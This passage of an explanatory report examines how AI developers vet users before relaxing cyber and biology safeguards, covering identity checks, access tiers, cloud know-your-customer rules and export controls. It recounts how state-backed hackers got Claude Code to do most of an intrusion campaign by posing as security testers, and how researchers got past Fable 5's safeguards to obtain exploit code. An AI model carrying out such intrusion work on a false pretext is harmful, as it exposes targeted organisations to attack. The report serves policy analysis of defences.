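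Phones and password managers can hold the same kind of credential, called a passkey, but many copy it to the owner's other devices. OpenAI lets people keep such passkeys as a second way to sign in but does not count them towards the hardware requirement. During registration, the hardware key must also send signed information about its model so that OpenAI can confirm the model is suitable.

OpenAI first told existing members to comply by 1 September 2026, then extended the deadline to 1 October. Members who switch off the account protection or no longer have a qualifying key registered can lose their approval, and must then repeat the identity check. Recovery is deliberately slow. Someone who has lost every key can use a saved recovery code, but then has to wait 48 hours, and support staff can't shorten the process or reset the password. Anyone who loses the codes as well may lose the account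 permanently. The rule is harsh on forgetful people, but it blocks the old trick of phoning support and pretending to be locked out.

The engineer can still give the key to the extortionist, or sign in and let him type, but she can no longer easily sell the same login to 50 strangers.

The hardware requirement applies to individuals. Organisations go through separate onboarding, in which OpenAI approves the organisation and its administrators decide which staff get access. An organisation's software typically reaches the model with an API key, a string of characters that anyone can copy. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts requests only from approved network addresses. It otherwise relies on a customer such as a hospital to know its own staff, so it needs to be sure that the customer really is a hospital.

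### Who is behind a company

The closest thing a company has to a passport is its entry in an official register, which shows that the company legally exists but may not show who owns it. A shell company, which exists legally but does no real business, can hide its owner completely if the firm that set it up never asked for identification. Under international standards against money laundering, firms that set up companies should ask for it.

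In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that form companies for customers check who those customers are. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries, posing as customers who wanted to set up a company confidentially. Sharman explains in a 2014 Global Anticorruption Blog post, also titled "Global Shell Games", that the team used 21 invented identities. Some looked harmless, while others resembled corrupt officials or people financing terrorism. The researchers also varied the wording at random so that they could attribute differences in the replies to the emails' content. Some emails mentioned international law or penalties, some offered extra money, and a plain version served as the comparison.

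In *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) report that 48% of the replies they received from firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any identity document. Firms were less compliant when offered a premium. Signs of corruption made firms less likely to reply, which could be a quiet form of refusal, but also reduced compliance. Reminding firms of international law had no significant overall effect.

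Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, also found, unexpectedly, that firms in the rich countries of the OECD complied significantly less than firms in developing countries or tax havens. Firms in tax havens did respond to mentions of international law. One plausible explanation is that governments had spent years pressuring tax havens while scrutinizing firms at home less. If so, enforcement mattered more than whether a rule existed.

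The researchers sent their first emails in 2011 and 2012, and some firms that asked for nothing at first might have demanded documents before completing a sale. AI companies also differ from formation agents because they would lose far more from a scandal than they earn from one customer. But they too earn money from the people they screen, and the effect of the premium suggests that they may check lucrative customers less carefully. A developer that accepts a registration certificate as proof of identity relies on the formation agent's checks, which in this experiment were often poor.

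### Networks of fraudulent accounts

Some attackers need thousands of accounts. In distillation, a group sends a trained model a massive number of questions and uses the answers to train its own model, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The group spreads the questions across many accounts because sending them all from one would be conspicuous.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude in this way. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could reach through legitimate use. It said one network had run more than 20,000 accounts at the same time. The figures are Anthropic's own and cover only the accounts it caught.

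Identity checks should work better against this kind of attack than against a lone extortionist, who needs to pass only once. A network of 24,000 accounts would have to pass 24,000 times, and a developer that compared faces and documents across accounts could notice repeats. This advantage disappears if most accounts never face a check. Anthropic asks for verification only in "a few use cases". The advantage also shrinks when one verified business passes on requests from many people whom the developer has never checked.

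### Customers of cloud computing

A developer's identity check controls access only to that developer's models. Someone with enough computing power can train a different model or run an open-weight one, and most people who want that much power rent it. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that companies renting out computing power be required to identify their largest customers.

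The proposal was partly a response to a gap in US export controls. From October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips through the cloud, and American cloud companies did not have to verify who their customers were. Under the proposal, the government would set a threshold in total computing operations, high enough to exclude ordinary customers. Cloud companies already record how many hours each customer uses each chip for billing, and they can convert those hours into operations. They would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records, look for fraud and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile supplied by the government.

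Egan and Heim prefer this to a ban on cloud access for China, which they expect would push Chinese customers towards other suppliers. They also note that a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while an exported chip cannot be recalled. They acknowledge that the threshold would need regular revision as training became more efficient, and that cloud companies would have to cooperate to prevent customers from evading it. The scheme was also designed to oversee the development of powerful models, so it would do little about someone who only used one.

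In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule along similar lines. According to the law firm Blank Rome, it would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes like those of banks, and to report foreigners who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

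A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip exports (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know that it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this notably low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already over the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS is taking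 public comments until 19 January 2027.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule requires chip suppliers to ask whether a foreign data-centre customer serves companies from the listed countries. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, WilmerHale adds, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation. Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to insist on answers, unlike the formation agents who ignored their own rules. But the answers depend on knowing who ultimately owns a company, which a well-made shell company hides.

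It is uncertain whether BIS had the power to make the rule. The bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, since the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill.

### Eligibility by nationality

The same legal question had come up five months earlier, when the directive on foreign nationals led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

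On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Legally, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models or releasing them to a foreign person. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented.

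The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The company therefore switched both models off for everybody.

Anthropic's ordinary identity check would not have solved the problem, because it accepts driving licences, which many governments issue to foreign residents. A passport shows citizenship, but a foreign passport doesn't show whether its holder is a lawful permanent resident, whom US export rules treat like a citizen. Checking is harder still for business customers, because requests may come from their staff or their own customers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued over the order, had employees in Canada.

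The letter gave no details of the government's concern, and accounts of it differ somewhat. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or got around its safeguards, and that Anthropic had declined a request to pause the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences. According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Fable 5 and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

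Anthropic considered this a minor finding. It reported that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 denied attackers little that they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result.

The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June it exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as crediting the company with "significant progress". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on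 30 June that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests in routine coding. This strengthened the safeguards on the model, but the company did not report any new way to tell foreign users from American ones.

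Lawyers doubted that the order was valid. One of the two provisions it cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet the restriction covered foreigners everywhere. The other lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Harvard Law Review argues that a person who sends a question and reads the reply never receives the model's parameters or code, so nothing has been "released" to them in the sense the regulations require. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

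Nationality is a crude test of risk. The order shut out security staff in allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign engineers, while an American extortionist would have remained eligible. A nationality test makes more sense if the danger is a hostile government, whose agents are more likely to be foreign, but those agents are also among the people best able to obtain a false document or recruit an American to sign in for them.

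### The privacy objection

All of these checks require people to give up information they might prefer to keep private. When Anthropic introduced its check, some users feared that the company would store their data and use it for other purposes, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'*. Anthropic says it asks for the minimum needed, encrypts the data, and does not train models on it or share it for marketing. It also says it uses the data only to confirm who people are, which is slightly overstated because its contract also lets Persona use the data to improve fraud prevention.

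A company's promises offer less protection against a breach. People cannot change their faces as they would a stolen password. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that attackers who broke into an outside support company might have obtained ID photographs of about 70,000 users, who had submitted them to dispute decisions about their age. Because Persona holds the images, a break-in at Anthropic would not by itself expose them. But Persona also runs checks for OpenAI and other clients, and storing so many images of passports and faces makes it an attractive target. Prompt deletion would reduce the damage. Anthropic says that Persona must delete the data within set time limits, though Anthropic's help page does not state them.

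Courts and governments can also demand the records. Anthropic says it will disclose identity data where valid legal process requires it, as any company must. For Fable 5, it also keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. An order served in that period could obtain both a person's verified name and what they had typed. Paying customers were never fully anonymous, since a bank knows who holds each card, but a passport and a selfie add a face, a date of birth and a much firmer link between the person and the account.

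That link matters most to people with something legitimate to hide, such as a security researcher in a country that prosecutes people for reporting software flaws. The companies mainly respond that verification is limited. Someone who doesn't qualify for Daybreak can still use ordinary ChatGPT. Anthropic's users have less choice, because the company may also ask them for identification during "routine platform integrity checks", even if they don't want a restricted capability.

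Rules on nationality would extend checks to even more users. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality. A developer that had to exclude foreigners from a general-purpose model would have to question every user, not just those who wanted help with hacking or pathogens.

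## Access levels for cybersecurity work

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

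The attackers had built software that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and split each break-in into small jobs, such as scanning a server or trying out a stolen password. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack.

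Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the hackers told it they worked for legitimate security firms and were carrying out defensive tests. The story was hard to disprove from the requests alone, because genuine testers do the same jobs with the same open-source tools. Anthropic eventually detected the hackers through their sustained activity, then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. Claude's errors had also hindered the hackers, who had to check its results because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

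Anthropic and OpenAI now ask for evidence before they relax their safeguards for people who say they do security work, and they relax them more for some users than for others.

### Anthropic's three levels

Until October 2026 Anthropic ran two separate schemes. Project Glasswing had given selected companies the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview since April, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) names CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Google and Nvidia among the partners. The other scheme, the original Cyber Verification Program, relaxed the safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. Anthropic merged the two on 6 October, as it announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

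Most programmers don't need special access, because Anthropic's general models review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. Safeguards on those models block most other security work. A new programme lifts some of the blocks for people whose jobs require it, such as penetration testers, who try to break into a system with its owner's permission, and red teams, which imitate real attackers. Both write exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw.

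The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page that the company revised on the same day.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, exploits, attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems |
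| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit; one on an individual's account | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three levels cover the same models: Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and their successors. Only the safeguards differ.

An applicant for Defense Access verifies their identity, describes their security work and accepts the terms. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) adds that individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities may qualify.

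Red Team Access requires more proof. A company's in-house red team must document the company's security programme, for instance with a current certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security. The team must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show its competence through certifications, published work or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as an entry in a public register. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

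Applicants must also attest that they protect their own access. Defense Access requires an organisation to use multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity in addition to a password, and to replace its API keys at least every seven days. Red Team Access also requires sign-in methods that resist phishing, accounts on the organisation's own domain, devices under its control, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

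Anthropic's console enforces some of these settings by keeping a workspace inactive until they are set correctly. Anthropic can't use the console to check whether a firm carried out its background checks properly, so it relies on the firm's screening to protect against insiders.

From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant sign-in and stop accepting static or long-lived API keys. Anyone who steals a key can use it until it expires, which can be several days even if keys are replaced weekly. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation instead, in which a program proves which system it is running on and receives a short-lived credential.

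At the two upper levels, an organisation can add only people from the team it named in its application, and every administrator counts towards the limit on the number of people. If an organisation using Anthropic's console exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it removes the extra people.

Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access "in depth in collaboration with the US government". "Collaboration" could mean anything from advice to a veto, and the difference matters a good deal to a grid operator outside the United States. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and list the work they could not do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify an applicant, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most infrastructure operators. Glasswing members move to Specialized Access without a new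 review for the models they already use.

Anthropic prohibits some activities at every access level: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. The ban on stated intent will catch only careless criminals, since criminals have no reason to reveal their plans. Safeguards outside cybersecurity, including those for biology, also apply at every level.

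Anthropic tested the levels on CyScenarioBench, a set of 10 challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each challenge five times under each set of safeguards. Help Net Security reports that, without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

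According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, almost the same as the 68% under Red Team Access. On these challenges, someone who obtains Red Team Access by deception therefore gets the model's full ability, with only monitoring and the threat of removal to prevent misuse. Under Defense Access the model succeeded 8% of the time, so an impostor would get much less. That figure is imprecise, though, because all four successes could have come from a single easy challenge. The test also didn't measure how often Defense Access blocks honest defensive work, and Anthropic warns approved users to expect some wrongful blocks.

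### A small testing firm applies

Suppose a two-year-old company with six penetration testers and no formal accreditation wants Red Team Access. An administrator applies from the company's Claude Console or Claude Enterprise account, verifies the business and her own identity, and attests to the security controls.

Anthropic would accept any one of four credentials in the firm's own name. Three depend on a formal status: a testing accreditation such as CREST, full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams, or authority to assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The fourth is a recent credit in that catalogue for finding a flaw. The firm has none of these, so it must supply all of the following:

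- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications, such as OSCP, whose candidates must break into practice machines
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

Some of these items are stronger evidence than others. Anthropic can confirm a certification with its issuer, but a redacted report may omit the names needed to verify it, and an accomplice could write a client reference. The one-year rule stops someone from registering a company to attack a hospital the following week, but a patient criminal group could set up a plausible firm in advance. The state-backed group that deceived Claude in 2025 had the resources to do this. Even a genuine certification shows that someone knows how to break into computers, and a criminal group would want to hire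 people with that skill.

While the firm waits for Red Team Access, it can use Defense Access if it qualifies. Once Anthropic approves the firm, an administrator assigns the six testers to a separate workspace. They can develop exploits and simulate attacks, but only for internal use, which covers the firm's own code, products and infrastructure, as well as independent research such as hunting for bug bounties (rewards companies pay for reports of flaws). They can't yet test clients' systems, which is the firm's source of income.

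To serve clients, a firm must register a "managed service" in a second application. The firm explains how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and names a security contact and a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. Each service needs its own approval, and a firm that serves clients without approval can lose its place in the programme.

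The second check makes sense because Anthropic has verified the firm but not its clients. If a client could type requests into the model, the firm's permissions would extend to people nobody had vetted. Under the managed-service rules, only the firm's staff may operate Claude, and the client receives finished work that the staff have reviewed, never the model's raw output.

Client work also makes it harder to establish authorisation. The firm knows it owns its own servers, but the extortionist could pose as the hospital's IT manager and hire the firm to "test" the patient-records system. Although a managed service would stop him from using Claude himself, the report he paid for would tell him how to get in. For each new client, the firm has to confirm that the person ordering the test has the authority to do so, because Anthropic's approval of the service can't establish that.

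If the firm instead wanted to sell a chatbot that clients could ask for exploits, it could not apply, because Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model. Anthropic does accept more limited defensive products, in which customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI began its programme in February 2026 as a pilot based on identity checks, with an invitation-only route for teams that needed more permissive models. By June it had three levels, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*. Everyone got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders got the same model with more precise safeguards, and a narrower group could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing and red teaming. In August the company replaced these with two levels above the standard one, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak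 Red for advanced testing.

OpenAI now sets the following permissions. "Reduced refusals" means that the model and its safeguards turn down fewer security requests.

| Models | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Reduced refusals |
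| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

As an exception, Blue users in a workspace or API organisation that OpenAI has approved for Red can get fewer refusals on the three models in that row. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber remains available only to customers who already had it.

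OpenAI and Anthropic therefore restrict their lower levels differently. Anthropic gives holders of Defense Access its newest models but blocks more of their requests. OpenAI relaxes the safeguards for Blue users mainly on older models, and treats them like any other customer on GPT-6.2. The hospital engineer would get a stronger model from Anthropic, but it might block more of her requests.

Individuals can apply for Blue but not Red, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. Applicants describe their organisation, its security capabilities and their planned work. OpenAI weighs their identity, the risk, the intended use and their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last criterion concerns the benefit of giving someone access, and it probably favours a large security company over an equally honest firm with six staff. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

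Blue and Red relax different safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) explained that Blue removed the system-level guardrails that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model could still refuse requests because its training was unchanged. For Red, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less and do better at some specialised tasks.

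OpenAI measured the difference with its own set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. Blue barely changed GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate, raising it from 1.5% with standard safeguards to 2.0%. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of the requests, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The test is weak evidence about Blue's value for malware analysis or code review, because OpenAI designed it around requests that Blue isn't meant to unlock.

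A model that refuses less is not always more useful. In another of OpenAI's internal tests, which scored models on finding vulnerabilities and writing good reports about them, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thinks it scored lower because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

Some controls remain even under Red. Reduced refusals are off by default. An administrator must enable them for chosen staff or projects, and the user must turn them on for the request. Users must have authorisation for every system they test, and they may not resell their access or put it into a product for customers. OpenAI can still block, slow or reroute a risky request after approval.

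GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November 2026, comes with further restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model is trained to stay within the scope researchers set, which guards against the model's own errors as well as misuse by the user. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), relaying CyberScoop's reporting, adds that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

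OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that vetting is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that it adds to the other safeguards.

### Results without direct access

Many defenders don't need direct access to a powerful model. A hospital engineer, for example, mainly wants her patient-records system repaired, and another company could run the model and send her the fix.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest danger, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards something harmful. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do so. Anthropic gives the example of a tool that uses Mythos to suggest patches but gives the user no way to ask for an exploit.

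Claude Security is a scanning service for customers on Anthropic's enterprise plans. A user selects a code repository and Mythos 5 scans it. The service returns each flaw with a category, a severity rating, a measure of confidence and a suggested fix. A person must approve every patch before anyone can apply it. The scan doesn't give users access to Mythos, so if they want help with the repair, they use the models their organisation already has access to.

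Security companies can offer similar results to their customers. In June 2026, OpenAI launched a partner programme that let vendors put GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into their products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A small clinic that has no security staff and would never apply for Daybreak can benefit as a customer of a vetted vendor, without being vetted itself.

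Scan results can still help an attacker. If the extortionist uploads the hospital's stolen source code to a scanner, the list of flaws shows him where to attack, even without a working exploit. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code the customer owns, so the service is safer if someone checks ownership. Published patches carry a similar risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the repaired flaw.

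Results-only access also suits some jobs better than others. A penetration tester often has to adapt to what she finds and prove that an attacker could get in, so a fixed tool that returns patches would not help her much. She needs direct access, which requires the stricter vetting.

### Wrongful refusals and exclusion

The safeguards on general models block a lot of legitimate security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Vetting should reduce these refusals, but it can also wrongly exclude people, and OpenAI's support staff can't overturn or explain a failed identity check.

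OpenAI requires individual Blue users to turn on Advanced Account Security, even if they belong to a business workspace. But it doesn't offer that setting for accounts that an enterprise manages or that use a domain the enterprise has claimed. An engineer who applied on her own with a work account could therefore need a setting that she can't turn on. She would have to contact support, use a different account or wait for her employer to apply.

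The access levels burden independent researchers more than company staff, because independent researchers normally can't apply for the upper levels at either company, however skilled they are. A lone researcher who finds a flaw may have to show that it is exploitable before a software maker takes it seriously. Defense Access lets her validate the vulnerability, but developing an exploit requires Red Team Access. She could register a company, but unless it held one of Anthropic's preferred credentials, she would have to find a second certified tester and wait a year.

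There is a defensible reason to limit access to organisations, which have an address, a register entry and staff who may notice a colleague's misconduct. A lone applicant offers fewer things to check. But the rule uses employment as a stand-in for trustworthiness, so it excludes honest freelancers and can admit dishonest employees of approved firms.

The Vanguard USA also cites a TechCrunch report that some researchers consider Daybreak Blue too limited and say it puts them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Those attackers don't apply for access, so in this respect the restrictions limit only the people who follow them.

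Another concern is that the AI companies choose which security firms get access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depend on access to models. If one testing firm gets Red Team Access in two weeks and its rival waits three months, the rival may lose clients for reasons unrelated to its work. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell their own security tools, so they have a commercial interest in the market whose firms they vet.

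Approved users can also lose access through no fault of their own. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 frustrated its security and technology customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

The developers reply that exclusion is rarely complete. Anthropic lets rejected applicants keep using its general models and any lower level they qualified for, and they can reapply after seven days with better evidence. This remedy is more useful than the one OpenAI offers people who fail its identity check, although applicants have to guess what was missing if Anthropic doesn't tell them. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. The credits help with cost, but a maintainer who wants to develop exploits still needs the backing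 of an organisation.

### The case for giving defenders access first

Both companies justify their programmes by arguing for differential access, which means giving defenders a capability earlier or more fully than attackers. OpenAI predicted in February 2026 that many providers would soon offer models capable of cyberattacks, including open-weight models. If so, refusing everyone access would only delay the danger. Defenders who get the capability first can repair flaws before attackers have it, after which attackers cannot exploit those flaws with any model.

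Project Glasswing provides some evidence that defenders can use the time. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these have been rated critical or high severity so far. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some of the partners. The survey drew on 33 reports, and ETV Bharat notes that organisations classified their findings differently.

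These figures count flaws found, and a count of flaws repaired would be more reassuring. They also don't show how many of the flaws the partners would have found with publicly available models. If ordinary Claude would have found most of them, restricted access to Mythos contributed less than the total suggests.

OpenAI's examples are smaller, but their outcomes are easier to trace. Its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. An attacker could have combined them to corrupt the browser's memory and escape one of its protective barriers. OpenAI reported the flaws to Google, which issued a fix. Later, OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to search the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and prepared patches for 948 potential issues at a cost of $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA.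 That is about $1,300 per issue, which a software company could easily afford, as could a criminal group that obtained a similar model.

The Next Web calls the argument a reasonable but unfalsifiable bet, because nobody can prove that the window for defenders closed at the right moment. Parts of it are testable, though. Researchers could count how many of the flaws defenders found were patched before attackers exploited them, and compare restricted models with the best open-weight models available at the same date. A one-year lead would give defenders useful time, but most of that benefit is lost if attackers can download something nearly as good, while the freelancer who can't get Red Team Access is still at a disadvantage.

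Defenders also have to get the flaws they find patched. The model may find a flaw in an afternoon, but a maintainer has to review the patch, a supplier has to ship it, and a hospital has to install it without disrupting patient care. If the hospital takes six months, its records stay exposed during that time to anyone who works out what the patch fixed.

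## Access to biological capabilities

A security researcher can do legitimate work alone on a laptop, and Anthropic's Defense Access is open to some individuals. Biology programmes, by contrast, mainly admit organisations. Developing a vaccine takes a laboratory, materials and usually colleagues, so it is less clear why a lone applicant would need detailed help with a virus than why a lone bug hunter would need an exploit.

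### Why developers vet laboratories

If the vaccine researcher with the question about viral surface proteins works at a university, a developer can look at much more than her own account of herself. The university employs biosafety staff and controls who enters its laboratories. If it takes money from the US National Institutes of Health for work with engineered DNA, it must have a committee that reviews such experiments. The FBI has checked anyone there who handles the most dangerous pathogens. The university could also lose grants and permits if it lied.

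A self-taught biologist working from home may well be honest, since people do good computational biology without a laboratory. But the developer has only his passport and his own explanation to examine.

OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company's plan for using AI against biological threats, promises access to institutions with suitable "mission, expertise, governance, and safeguards". It also notes that progress in biology depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing. That is a reason to give the strongest models to people who can use these resources, though an employee who turns malicious could use them too.

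### OpenAI's four routes

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as highly capable in biology, and gave it stronger safeguards against misuse. Such safeguards also obstruct honest researchers, and OpenAI now offers organisations four ways to bypass some of them.

| Route | Who qualifies | What OpenAI weighs | What approval gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions that have a service agreement with OpenAI | Biosafety, security controls, intended use | More detailed answers on dual-use topics |
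| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose biology research fits their mission | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, proposed uses, controls on insiders | OpenAI's mainline models for approved research |
| GPT-Rosalind | Selected companies and research institutes, and some US and allied government teams | Benefit to health, legitimate research, security and governance | OpenAI's most capable biology model |
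| Rosalind Biodefense | Teams in any country that are building defences against disease | Biosecurity, access controls, readiness of the team | Free use of GPT-Rosalind |

Under OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, models still refuse anything associated with weaponisation or other acute risks, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse. An institution has to request the application form from its account representative, so a small laboratory without a contract cannot easily apply. A contract makes it easier to hold an institution to its promises, but it is poor evidence that the institution has good biosafety practices.

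The second route has the most detailed terms. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to attest that they have channels for reporting misconduct and basic controls against insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access, and background checks "where appropriate". They must also name someone who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme. If an organisation suspects misuse or unauthorised access, it has 24 hours to tell OpenAI.

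False statements on the form are a breach of contract, and OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. If someone uses a customer's access in violation of the terms, the customer must also cover other people's resulting claims against OpenAI, unless it is a government body that the law bars from agreeing to this. This liability gives a university's lawyers a reason to care who logs in. It is a weaker deterrent against the worst outcome, an epidemic, because no university could pay for the damage.

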